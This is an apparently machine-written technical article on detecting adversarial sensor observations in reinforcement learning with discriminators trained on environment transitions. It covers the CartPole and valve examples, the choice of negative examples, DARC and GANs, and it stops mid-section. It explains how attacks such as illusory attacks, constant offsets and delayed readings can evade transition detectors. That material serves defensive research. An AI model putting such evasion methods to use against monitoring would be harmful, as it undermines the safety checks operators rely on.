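# Detecting adversarial observations with a discriminator trained on environment transitions, and how such detectors fail

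## What is an adversarial observation, and why might a transition reveal it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. These agents play video games, drive simulated cars and control robots. They choose their actions based on sensor readings, so anyone who can change the readings can influence the actions. An adversarial observation is a reading that an attacker has altered to make the agent act badly, without changing the environment.

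A real environment changes from one moment to the next according to regularities such as the laws of motion. An attacker who alters readings one at a time can easily violate these regularities, and several kinds of detector look for such violations. One is the discriminator, a classifier that learns from examples to tell the real environment's transitions from other transitions.

### The agent loop

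Gymnasium is a widely used library of test environments, and its documentation page *Cart Pole* describes a small example that researchers often use. A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. At each step, the agent receives four readings: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. The agent earns one point per step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the maximum score is 500.

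Each step of the loop has four parts:

- the environment is in a state s, its true condition;
- the sensors report an observation o;
- the agent applies its policy, the rule that assigns actions to observations, and takes an action a;
- the environment moves to a next state s', and the sensors report a new observation o'.

The environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a rule for rewards and a transition probability p(s' | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A detector therefore needs only a single step, not the earlier history, to judge whether the next state was likely.

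In a plain MDP the agent reads the state directly. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it receives only an observation, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the state, as when a cart has no velocity sensor. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat POMDPs as closer to many practical tasks and record each interaction as state, observation, action and next state. A detector of false readings also needs the next observation, o', so the transition tuple used here is (s, o, a, o'). An agent in operation rarely has a trusted source for s, and without one the tuple becomes (o, a, o').

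### What the attacker can and cannot do

Attackers can target the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy, according to Wu and colleagues. The standard formulation of the attack on observations comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, who named it the state-adversarial MDP. The attacker is a function ν that takes the true state s and returns a substitute ν(s). One step then runs as follows:

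o = ν(s), a ~ π(· | o), s' ~ p(· | s, a)

Here π is the agent's policy, and "~" means "is drawn at random from". The agent acts on the substitute, but the environment transitions from the true state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a GPS position. If the position is wrong, the car may steer into a wall, even though the wall and the car's steering are unchanged.

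The attacker must also stay within limits, because the problem would be trivial if it could report anything. For each state s, the attacker can only choose a substitute from a set B(s), which usually contains states close to s, such as those within the sensor's error.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish adversarial observations from the sensor errors in a POMDP, which have fixed probabilities, whereas an attacker picks the worst permitted reading for the policy at hand. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, prove that for any attacker with a fixed strategy, there is a POMDP that poses the same learning problem to the agent. The two positions are compatible because the agent does not know which attacker it will meet, and the POMDP that matches a given attacker can be too large to solve.

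Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that any loss comes from the agent's own poor choice of action. Their CartPole experiments show that small changes to the readings can cause such a loss. Five separately trained agents all scored a perfect 500 on clean readings. The researchers then shifted each of the four readings by a random amount of at most 0.05, which is just under 3 degrees for the pole's angle. The average score fell to about 291, though one agent still scored 500 and another scored only 116. When the researchers instead searched 32 candidate readings at every step for a damaging one, the average score was similar, at 300.

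### Why two readings can give away what one does not

Franzmeyer and colleagues show a CartPole sequence under a standard observation attack in which the cart appears to jump sideways. Each frame looks ordinary on its own, but the cart could not have made that jump between frames under the environment's rules.

algorithmsbooks' *Cart-Pole* gives the update for position x and velocity v over a time step Δt, with acceleration a:

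x → x + vΔt

v → v + aΔt

A version of the program on docs.rs, with the same constants as Gymnasium's, sets the time step at 0.02 seconds. Suppose the cart is at position 0.10 with velocity 0.50, and the agent pushes right. The next position is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.11. It would also be 0.11 after a push to the left, because a push changes the velocity first. With these constants and a nearly upright pole, one push changes the velocity by roughly 0.2, which shifts the position by only about 0.004 one step later.

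Suppose the attacker reports a position of 0.30 instead of 0.11. This position is well inside the track, and the cart may have passed it many times in training. But to move from 0.10 to 0.30 in one step, the cart would need a velocity of 10, and its velocity in the previous reading was 0.50. No available action can change the velocity that much in one step. The false reading is therefore implausible only when it is checked as part of the tuple (o, a, o').

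A transition can reveal smaller alterations in the same way. An attacker might add 0.05 to one position reading and subtract 0.05 from the next. Each change is small compared with the track, but together they create a false movement of 0.10, ten times the cart's true movement in one step of the example.

To test this, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next reading from the current reading and action, and flagged an attack whenever the prediction error exceeded a set threshold. This method detected two standard kinds of attack in nearly every case. Ten people who knew nothing about such attacks also identified the standard ones with high accuracy after watching short videos of CartPole and a swinging pendulum.

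Some attacks, however, produce transitions that look normal. If the attacker adds the same 0.05 to every position reading, the differences between readings stay correct. CartPole doesn't use the cart's absolute position to calculate its motion, so later transitions still follow the environment's rules. Attacks are even easier to hide in a randomly varying environment, where many next readings are plausible. Franzmeyer and colleagues designed illusory attacks, which exploit both weaknesses to keep the sequence of readings close or identical in distribution to a clean one.

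### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Most detectors give each step an anomaly score, which is higher when the step looks less normal, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold can detect attacks earlier or more often, but it also tends to cause more false alarms.

Suppose a cart has a slightly noisy position sensor. Each step's score is the gap between the reported position and the expected one, in hundredths of a unit. Five clean steps score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. An attack then begins, and its four steps score 5, 6, 8 and 9, in that order.

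| Threshold | Clean steps that set off an alarm | Attacked steps that set off an alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 0 steps |
| 7.5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 steps |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that set off an alarm, which here is 20% or zero. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the attack to the first alarm.

A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the attacked step scores higher in 18 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a clean and an attacked step, so the AUROC is 0.90. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

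A false-positive rate can be measured per step or per episode. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the threshold of their prediction network to a false-positive rate of 3%, which is a share of episodes because they classified whole trajectories. If each clean step instead carried an independent 3% risk of a false alarm, a 500-step episode would almost certainly contain at least one. To keep the risk at 3% for the whole episode, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on only about one clean step in 16,000.

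A high AUROC does not guarantee a timely alarm either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated moon landing with nine kinds of fault. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, also had the longest average delay, at 272 steps out of a possible 334. A missed fault counted as the full 334 steps. The delay was long because the researchers had set the alarm threshold at the highest score in a sample of clean steps. Faulty steps usually scored above clean ones, but seldom above that maximum. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would have raised alarms on 38% of clean ones.

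The choice of clean steps for the comparison also matters, because scores can rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues compared late, faulty steps with early, clean ones, one detector in the benchmark had an AUROC of 0.901. Its AUROC fell to 0.539, little better than guessing, when the clean steps came from the same moments of the episode as the faulty ones.

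Two of the faults bear directly on the CartPole argument. In the first, the researchers shuffled some sensors' values across time. Each value was a real reading from that sensor, but the order no longer matched the lander's motion, and a detector that examined short runs of readings reached an AUROC of 0.999. In the second, they replaced each reading with the true one from up to ten steps earlier. Delayed readings look normal individually and mostly follow each other correctly, so the main clue is that they don't match the actions. The best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.697 on this fault.

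### Unusual, false and harmful

An alarm from a transition detector means that a step was unusual. Operators may instead want to know whether a reading was false or whether the agent is about to fail, but an unusual step doesn't establish either.

- An observation is unusual, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it is unlikely or impossible under the conditions that produced the training data. For a transition detector this includes a normal reading that follows wrongly from the one before.
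- It is false when it differs from what the untouched sensor would have reported.
- It is harmful when the agent, by acting on it, does worse than it otherwise could.

A robot that enters a building with black ceilings receives observations that are unusual but not adversarial. The camera is accurate and the colour of the ceiling does not affect the robot's work, yet neural networks often become highly uncertain in such buildings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, uses this case to argue that detectors should take the task into account.

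A reading can also be false without breaking the environment's rules or harming the agent. Suppose an attacker adds 0.01 to every CartPole position reading from the first step. Gymnasium starts each episode with the cart anywhere within 0.05 of the centre, so the shifted starting position usually still falls within the normal range. All later transitions follow CartPole's dynamics, and the agent has more than two units of track on either side, so the shift should not hurt its performance.

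False readings can be harmless even when they change what the agent does. In a grid-navigation task, Venkatesh and colleagues ran a standard attack that changed the agent's preferred action in 28% of the states it visited, but the average return only fell from 4.08 to 4.06. Under the same limit on alterations, an attack that searched for harmful readings reduced the return to about −21. The size of an alteration is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Zhang and colleagues instead prove that the loss is at most a constant times the largest shift in the agent's choice of actions that a permitted reading can cause.

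An agent can cause harm without being attacked. A half-trained CartPole agent may observe that the pole leans slightly right but push left. The observation is accurate and ordinary, and the fault is in the policy. In robots, such failures can also arise from many related errors over a run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that checks on individual inputs and outputs do not fully capture these failures. Its monitoring system, Sentinel, therefore includes a separate model that uses video of the robot to assess whether the task is progressing.

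Measurements on robots suggest a fairly weak link between unusual inputs and failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested how well five detectors of unusual inputs predicted failures of π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on familiar tasks and between 0.55 and 0.70 on unfamiliar ones. With a real robot, one detector reached 0.78 on familiar kitchen tasks but 0.63 on unfamiliar ones.

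## How is a discriminator trained to recognise the environment's transitions?

A discriminator learns to distinguish between two sets of transition tuples. One set comes from the real environment with no attacker present. The other contains negative examples, which stand for everything the environment would not produce. The trained discriminator's output then serves as a score for new tuples.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a discriminator that takes the full tuple (s, o, a, o') and flags adversarial observations. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors of unusual conditions, none of which learns from negative examples. The closest work is *Model-based Offline Policy Optimization with Adversarial Network* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which trained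 a discriminator on tuples of state, action, next state and reward, with negatives from a learned model of the environment. It used the discriminator's output to lower the agent's rewards during training, not to raise alarms. The design described here therefore combines parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly for other purposes.

### The procedure

1. Collect clean tuples. The agent runs without an attacker, and the developer records s, o, a and o' at every step. The recordings have to cover normal operation. Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, trained classifiers of this kind on climate-control devices and recommends sampling all hours of the day and all days of the week.
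2. Choose the negative examples. They can be shuffled tuples, random noise, known attacks or transitions from an altered simulator.
3. Train the classifier. For each tuple x it outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, and training pushes this number towards 1 for clean tuples and towards 0 for negatives.
4. Calibrate a threshold on clean episodes that played no part in training.
5. Score live tuples, and raise an alarm when D(x) falls below the threshold.

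Training in step 3 minimises the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy:

loss = −(average of log D(x) over clean tuples) − (average of log(1 − D(x)) over negatives)

The loss is highest for confident mistakes. For a negative example, it is 0.69 if the classifier outputs a D of 0.5 and 4.6 if it outputs 0.99.

Step 4 needs separate episodes because a neural network usually scores the tuples it trained on too favourably, so a threshold based on them would be too strict for new tuples and cause extra false alarms. Mittag and colleagues recorded four separate groups of clean episodes for each trained agent: 30 to fit the detectors, 20 to measure how scores normally change during an episode, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for the test. They set most thresholds so that 95% of clean calibration steps raised no alarm. At that rate, a clean CartPole episode of 500 steps would still produce about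 25 false alarms.

Setting a threshold for a lower false-positive rate requires more clean data. Twenty episodes of 500 steps provide 10,000 scores, which is plenty for a rate of 5% per step. Keeping the risk of a false positive at 3% over a whole episode requires a rate of one step in 16,000, and 10,000 scores are too few to set that threshold because, on average, fewer than one of them would lie beyond it.

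Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, used conformal prediction, a formal version of step 4. They sorted their model's errors on clean transitions and took the threshold from a chosen position in the list. Because this threshold is computed from clean data alone, it can only control how often clean steps set off an alarm. The share of attacks it catches depends on the attacks, although they describe the result as a guarantee on the share of anomalies that the detector catches.

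In step 5, the tuple is complete as soon as o' arrives, so the detector can raise an alarm before the agent acts on o'. The alarm does not show which reading is false. Suppose the cart's reported positions are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.12, and only the middle one is false. Both the jump to 0.30 and the jump back are impossible, so the detector should raise two alarms. The second would come when the correct reading of 0.12 arrives.

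### Where the true state comes from

There are three possible sources for the true state s.

- A simulator stores the true state at every step, so s is freely available during training. This doesn't help once the agent leaves the simulator.
- A trusted sensor measures the state through a channel that the attacker can't reach. A vehicle might compare its GPS position with a count of its wheel rotations, for example. Such a sensor usually covers only part of the state.
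- A running estimate combines earlier readings and actions into a best guess of the current state. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds a defence on a similar idea, a belief about the true state given the altered observation.

The running estimate is the least secure of these, because it depends on the readings that may be false. An attacker who shifts the readings slowly can shift the estimate with them, so that the two still match.

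The state s should also come from the same source in training and in operation. If a discriminator trains on exact simulator states and later receives estimates, ordinary estimation error can make clean tuples look abnormal.

A detector that sees only (o, a, o') cannot compare a reading with the state s. The transitions alone do not expose an attacker who adds the same 0.05 to every position reading, whereas comparing the readings with a trusted s would do so immediately.

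Without the true state, the detector also has less evidence about what the next reading should be. A cart without a velocity sensor might report a position of 0.10 while moving left or right at a speed of 0.5, so the next reading could be 0.09 or 0.11. The true state s includes the velocity, which determines the correct reading. If an attacker replaces 0.11 with 0.09, (o, a, o') is therefore still plausible, but (s, o, a, o') is not. Developers can recover some of the missing evidence by including a few earlier readings in o.

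### What the output measures

Suppose that a tuple x has probability p(x) in the real environment and q(x) under the source of negatives, and that both training sets are the same size. (For continuous readings, p and q are densities.) The tuple then contributes this amount to the expected loss:

−p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x))

If the classifier is flexible enough to choose D(x) separately for every tuple, it can minimise this expression one tuple at a time. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

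p(x) / D(x) = q(x) / (1 − D(x))

and solving for D(x) gives the best possible output, written D*:

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

It follows that 1 − D*(x) equals q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Dividing one by the other removes the shared denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

log [D*(x) / (1 − D*(x))] = log [p(x) / q(x)]

The left side is the logit, the number a neural network computes just before it converts its output to the range from 0 to 1. The right side is the logarithm of the density ratio, which measures how much more likely the tuple is in the real environment than among the negatives. A tuple nine times as likely in the real environment as among the negatives has a D* of 0.9 and a logit of about 2.2, while one equally likely under both has a D* of 0.5 and a logit of zero.

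The result is standard. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) derives it for generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator trains against a generator of fake samples. *DexDICE* (2026), a method for learning from expert demonstrations, applies the same formula to state-action pairs.

D* is the probability that a tuple came from the clean set, given that it was drawn from an equal mixture of clean tuples and the chosen negatives. It is not the probability that no attack is taking place, because the formula doesn't include the real frequency of attacks, and real attacks may look nothing like the negatives.

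Training on unequal numbers of clean tuples and negatives shifts every logit by the same constant. With three negatives for every clean tuple, each logit falls by log 3, or about 1.1. *E-valuator* (2025), which monitors the trajectories of AI agents, corrects for this by multiplying the estimated ratio by a factor based on the class proportions. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) uses equal numbers from both classes in each training batch, so it needs no correction. A detector that only raises an alarm can also skip the correction, because a constant doesn't change the order of the scores and the calibrated threshold shifts with them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores which rank all inputs in the same order have the same AUROC, and the same false-positive rate at any chosen detection rate.

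They also caution that the formula describes an ideal classifier, and that a real one may approach that ideal extremely slowly. A trained network's logit therefore only estimates the log density ratio, and the estimate is least reliable where training examples are scarce.

### Four reasons for a low score

A low score shows that a tuple is unusual but not which part of it is. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of the whole tuple is the product of four simpler chances:

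p(s, o, a, o') = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(o' | s, o, a)

The same holds for q. The logarithm turns products into sums, so the log density ratio has four terms:

log p/q = log [p(s) / q(s)] + log [p(o | s) / q(o | s)] + log [p(a | s, o) / q(a | s, o)] + log [p(o' | s, o, a) / q(o' | s, o, a)]

| Term | What a very low value can flag | CartPole example |
|---|---|---|
| s | An unfamiliar state | The cart is near the end of the track, where the trained agent hardly ever goes |
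| o given s | A sensor that disagrees with the state | The cart is at 0.11 and the reading is 0.30 |
| a given s and o | Changed behaviour | The agent pushes left on readings where it used to push right |
| o' given s, o and a | Impossible dynamics, or a false next reading | The position jumps by 0.20 in one step |

An attack on the observations mainly affects the terms for o and o'. The action term usually stays normal, because the agent still applies its usual policy to whatever observation it receives. It changes when the policy changes, so it can cause false alarms if the agent keeps learning. The state term can fall during an attack if bad actions take the agent somewhere new, but an accurate observation of a rare situation lowers it just as much.

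The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* similarly separates sensory shifts from semantic shifts. A sensory shift changes the observations but not the dynamics, as when a car trained by day drives at night. A semantic shift changes the dynamics, for instance by altering the tyres' friction. Prashant and colleagues distinguish states that the agent rarely met in training from changes in the environment's transitions. They note that detectors of changed transitions can miss unfamiliar states.

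The discriminator's logit is the sum of the four terms, so a high value in one can offset a low value in another. Suppose a tuple's state is 50 times as common in the clean data as among the negatives, which contributes log 50, or about +3.9. Its next reading is 20 times as likely under the negatives as under the clean data, which contributes about −3.0. If the other two terms are zero, the logit is +0.9 and D* is 0.71. The detector would rate the tuple as probably clean, although its transition is suspicious.

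Mittag and colleagues scored familiarity and transitions separately, though with other kinds of detector. One scored only how unusual the combination of state and action was. Another, ACTI, scored the transition with two learned models, one that predicts the next state and one that works backwards from it. Across six environments and four kinds of fault, the first had an average AUROC of 0.862 and ACTI had 0.958. Combining both scores gave 0.957, so adding the familiarity score did not help on average. It did help on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, where it raised the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.966.

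### How the negatives decide what is learned: a valve

A small example shows how much depends on q. An agent controls a valve whose sensor can report "open", "closed" or "leaking". After the action "open valve", the true next reading is "open" with probability 0.9, "closed" with probability 0.1 because the valve sometimes sticks, and never "leaking". Clean and negative examples differ only in o', so only the term for o' matters.

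Suppose first that the negatives are uniform, so each reading has probability 1/3. For "open", D* is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.33) = 0.73. For "closed" it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.33) = 0.23, and for "leaking" it is 0. This order is sensible because rarer readings get lower scores.

Now suppose the developer expects one particular attack and uses negatives in which the observation is always "closed". For "open", D* is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0) = 1. For "closed", it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. For "leaking", both probabilities are zero, so D* is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

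| Negatives | D* for "open" | D* for "closed" | D* for "leaking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the three readings | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Always "closed" | 1 | 0.09 | undefined |
| Half uniform, half always "closed" | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0 |

All three rows use the same environment and differ only in their negatives. The discriminator learns how the environment differs from those particular negatives, rather than what is normal in any absolute sense.

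A trained network still returns a number for "leaking", even though that entry is undefined. No training example has directly influenced that number, so a reading that is impossible in the real environment might receive a high score. The mixture in the last row avoids this because some of its negatives are "leaking". Bitterwolf and colleagues advise more generally that the negatives should cover every possible input, so that the score is defined everywhere.

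The score of 1 for "open" is also a problem. An attacker might hide a stuck valve by always reporting "open", and a discriminator trained against "closed" would rate each false report as certainly clean.

Even with good negatives, the discriminator can't distinguish some false observations from real ones. With uniform negatives, a false report of "closed" gets a D* of 0.23, the same as a valve that is really stuck. A threshold above 0.23 catches the false report but also raises a false alarm on 10% of clean steps, and a threshold below 0.23 misses the report.

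### Comparing sources of negatives

Tests on images confirm that the choice of negatives can matter more than any other part of the design. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to recognise photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. One version used cropped and enlarged pieces of the same photographs as negatives, and the other used pictures from a collection of 80 million small images. Both were tested on distinguishing CIFAR-10 from LSUN, a set of pictures neither had trained on. The version trained with crops had an AUROC of 0.370, which is worse than guessing, while the version trained with the large collection had an AUROC of 0.973.

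However, neither choice was always better. When the normal images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, the crops reached 0.950 against LSUN, while the large collection reached only 0.838. A developer who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't tell in advance which negatives will work best.

For transition tuples, there are four obvious sources. They differ in which terms of the log density ratio they leave in the score.

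| Source | How to make a negative | Terms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled next observations | Replace o' with the o' of another clean tuple | o' only |
| Random noise | Draw every value at random from its range | All four |
| Known attacks | Run an attack on the agent's readings | Mainly o and o' |
| Altered simulator | Change the physics and record what happens | o', and s if the agent ends up in different states |

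Shuffling takes little compute. It also leaves the negatives with the same states, readings and actions as the clean tuples, so the first three terms cancel and the score depends only on whether o' follows from the rest. Every shuffled o' is a real reading, so the discriminator cannot succeed by detecting unusual individual values.

Shuffling is limited because it never produces a reading that the sensor hasn't reported before. If the valve agent opens and closes the valve equally often, and closing works as reliably as opening, the shuffled readings are half "open" and half "closed". After "open valve", D* is 0.64 for "open" and 0.17 for "closed", but undefined for "leaking".

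Shuffled negatives may also be too easy. In CartPole, a randomly chosen position is usually much further from the current one than the cart could move in a single step. A classifier can reject most of these negatives with a rough distance check, so learning the exact motion would barely improve its accuracy. It may then miss a false shift of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem for images as a "density chasm", in which the classifier estimates the density ratio between two classes poorly because they are very easy to separate. A developer can make the task harder by taking the replacement o' from a similar state. If the states are too similar, however, the negatives become ordinary transitions, which the classifier can't learn to distinguish from the real ones.

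Random noise has the best practical record with sensor data. Sipple generated negatives by drawing each sensor's value independently and uniformly from a range slightly wider than the recorded one. Some of these negatives combine values that are normal individually but wrong together. For example, a thermostat might report a common room temperature and a common target temperature that don't match because the heating has failed. On benchmark datasets and data from real climate-control devices, classifiers trained with these negatives had significantly higher AUROCs than the established methods in the comparison. Google used the method to predict failures among more than 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings.

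Some random negatives will be normal by accident, but fewer will be as the number of readings grows. If the normal range covers 90% of the box in each dimension, then with two readings at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of random points can be normal. With the twelve readings in a CartPole tuple (four each in s, o and o'), the limit is 28%. The true share is far smaller, because o also has to agree with s, and o' has to follow from both.

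The same effect becomes a weakness when there are very many readings. Almost all the noise is then so far from real data that the classifier learns little about small deviations. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that an ideal discriminator trained against uniform noise ranks inputs by their probability under the clean data. Ranking by probability often fails for images. Random noise therefore seems a reasonable choice for a cart with four sensors, but a poor one for a robot with a camera. The evidence from buildings is also limited, because Sipple's classifiers judged a device's condition at one moment, not a transition after an action.

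If the developer knows the likely attack, negatives generated with that attack are the natural choice, and they are theoretically optimal as long as the real attack produces the same distribution. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong et al., 2022) generated adversarial observations offline to train its defence, which avoids the risk of attacking an agent while it operates, and tested the defence against four categories of attack. But an attacker can change methods, and the valve that always reads "closed" is an example of what can happen when they do.

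If a developer simulates an attack by altering o in a stored tuple, o no longer matches the recorded action a, which the agent chose in response to the original reading. In a real attack, the two would match because the agent acts on the false reading. A discriminator could learn to detect the mismatch, do well on its training data and miss real attacks. Altering only o' avoids this, because the agent has not yet acted on it.

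Negatives could also come from an altered simulator, whose transitions are consistent with each other but follow the wrong physics. To test their detector in CartPole, Prashant and colleagues changed gravity from 10 to values between 0.1 and 50, and the pole's length setting from 0.5 to values between 0.1 and 5. Using transitions from simulations like these as negatives would mainly train the discriminator to detect changed dynamics, since the simulated sensors still report the state correctly.

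A developer can combine several sources, as in the last row of the valve table. Zhang and colleagues also added clean examples to their negatives. If half of the negatives are clean, no tuple can be more than twice as likely in the clean set as in the negative set, so the ratio stays finite on clean data and D* never exceeds 0.67. They also added the same random noise to both classes, which made the AUROC much more stable during training. If only one class had noise, the classifier could separate the classes by the noise.

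### Isolating the dynamics with two classifiers

Negative examples from an altered simulator follow different transition rules from the environment's, but the agent may also visit different states in the simulator. The discriminator can then attribute a transition to the simulator merely because its state is common there. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem with a second classifier.

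Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC) was designed for training agents, not for detecting attacks. It trains an agent in a source domain where data is easy to collect, such as a simulator, so that the agent will work in a target domain, such as the real world. During training, it reduces the reward for transitions that are likely in the source but unlikely in the target. To find these transitions, it trains two classifiers with the logistic loss to distinguish target data from source data. One receives the state, action and next state, (s, a, s'), and the other receives only (s, a).

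With equal amounts of data from both domains, the ideal logits are

logit for (s, a, s') = log [p(s, a) / q(s, a)] + log [p(s' | s, a) / q(s' | s, a)]

logit for (s, a) = log [p(s, a) / q(s, a)]

where p stands for the target and q for the source. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the dynamics term:

difference = log [p(s' | s, a) / q(s' | s, a)]

Unequal amounts of data don't matter here, because they add the same constant to both logits, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the earlier example, the full logit of +0.9 was the sum of +3.9 for a familiar state and −3.0 for a suspicious transition. A classifier that sees everything except the next reading would return +3.9, and subtracting that from +0.9 gives the transition's −3.0.

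Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on a simulated robot arm with a joint that worked in the source domain but was broken in the target domain. The agent did considerably worse when they removed the second classifier, the one for (s, a). They also recorded the difference in logits while an agent trained in the source without DARC's correction. The difference fell steadily over the first 100,000 steps, which suggests that the agent was learning to rely on the joint that wouldn't work in the target. Once they switched on the correction, the difference rose, and it reached zero after about a million steps.

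Another experiment shows why the tuple should include the action. In one cell of a grid, "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the two domains. Because the agent that collected the data moved at random, each next cell had the same overall probability in both domains, and only the link between action and result differed. An earlier method, whose classifier did not receive the action, did not detect the change and succeeded in 0% of trials, compared with 80% for DARC.

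DARC requires every transition that is possible in the target to be possible in the source, which supplies the negatives. This keeps the density ratio finite on real data. An attack detector's negatives must also include the false transitions that an attacker might create, because the scores for those transitions are otherwise undefined.

These experiments support the subtraction, but they don't show how well it would work as an alarm. DARC uses the difference to adjust rewards over many thousands of transitions, where individual errors can average out, whereas an alarm may depend on a single step. The subtraction can also add the two classifiers' errors together. Overfitting is a particular risk when one of the datasets is small. DARC collected only one target transition for every ten from the source, and it performed poorly without random noise added to the classifiers' inputs, though too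 much noise also hurt performance. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) reports that agents trained with DARC usually do worse when deployed in the target domain, and attributes this to how DARC trains the agent in the source domain, not to the classifiers.

The same subtraction extends to the four-part tuple. Subtracting the output of a classifier for (s, o, a) from that of a classifier for (s, o, a, o') leaves the term for the next reading. Subtracting the output of a classifier for s alone from that of one for (s, o) leaves the term for a sensor that disagrees with the state. An operator could set a separate threshold for each term, so that an alarm would show whether the dynamics or the sensor looked wrong. If the negatives are made by shuffling next observations, the first subtraction is unnecessary because the other three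 terms are already zero.

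## What does a GAN add, and can its discriminator serve as the detector?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces its own negative examples. One neural network, the generator, makes fake samples, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other, so the fakes become more realistic. With a GAN, nobody has to choose the negatives for a transition detector by hand.

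The discriminator can serve as the detector, but it may perform poorly by the end of training, because a generator that imitates the environment perfectly leaves it nothing to learn from. Most fixes for this problem come from work on images from 2017 to 2021. Newer tests on agents, such as the 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues, mostly omit GANs.

### Training a GAN on transitions

The generator receives an observation o, an action a and some random numbers z, and returns a proposed next observation, G(o, a, z). The discriminator receives o, a and a next observation, which is either the real o' or the generator's proposal. Each round of training has three steps:

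1. Take clean tuples from the recordings, and have the generator propose a next observation for each pair of o and a.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on real tuples and falls on generated ones.
3. Adjust the generator so that the discriminator's output rises on its proposals.

The two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: (average of log D(o, a, o')) + (average of log(1 − D(o, a, G(o, a, z))))

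For a fixed generator, maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the logistic loss of an ordinary discriminator. Only the source of the negatives is different.

The generator needs the random numbers, z, when an action can have several results. For a valve that sticks one time in ten, it should return "open" for most values of z and "closed" for the rest. In *Learning Approximate Stochastic Transition Models*, Song, Grimm and colleagues (2017) trained GANs on random transitions of this kind, leaving out the action because a separate model can cover each action. Two standard types of GAN reproduced the true probabilities poorly, so the researchers changed the discriminator's loss. Such errors would also affect a detector, because if the generator returns "closed" too rarely, the discriminator learns to treat "closed" as a sign of real data.

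Each generated tuple keeps the o and a of a real one, so, as with shuffled negatives, the score depends only on whether o' follows from the rest. Unlike shuffling, a generator can produce readings that the sensor has never reported, and its outputs get harder to reject as it trains. Suppose the cart is at 0.10 and its next position should be 0.11. An untrained generator might produce −1.7, which the discriminator can reject with a rough distance check. As the generator gets closer, perhaps to 0.15 and later to 0.12, the discriminator has to learn the cart's motion more exactly.

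A small experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, shows why nearby negatives are useful. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points and to be unsure everywhere else, using 100 negatives. When the negatives came from a large square (coordinates from −50 to 50), the network stayed confident in empty areas around the clusters. When they came from a smaller square (−20 to 20), it was confident only on the clusters, and was unsure even in the outer part of the large square, where it had no negatives.

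### What happens when the generator succeeds

The best possible discriminator outputs D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where q is now the generator's distribution. GAN training pushes q towards p. If the two become equal, then for every tuple that the environment can produce,

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p(x)) = 1/2

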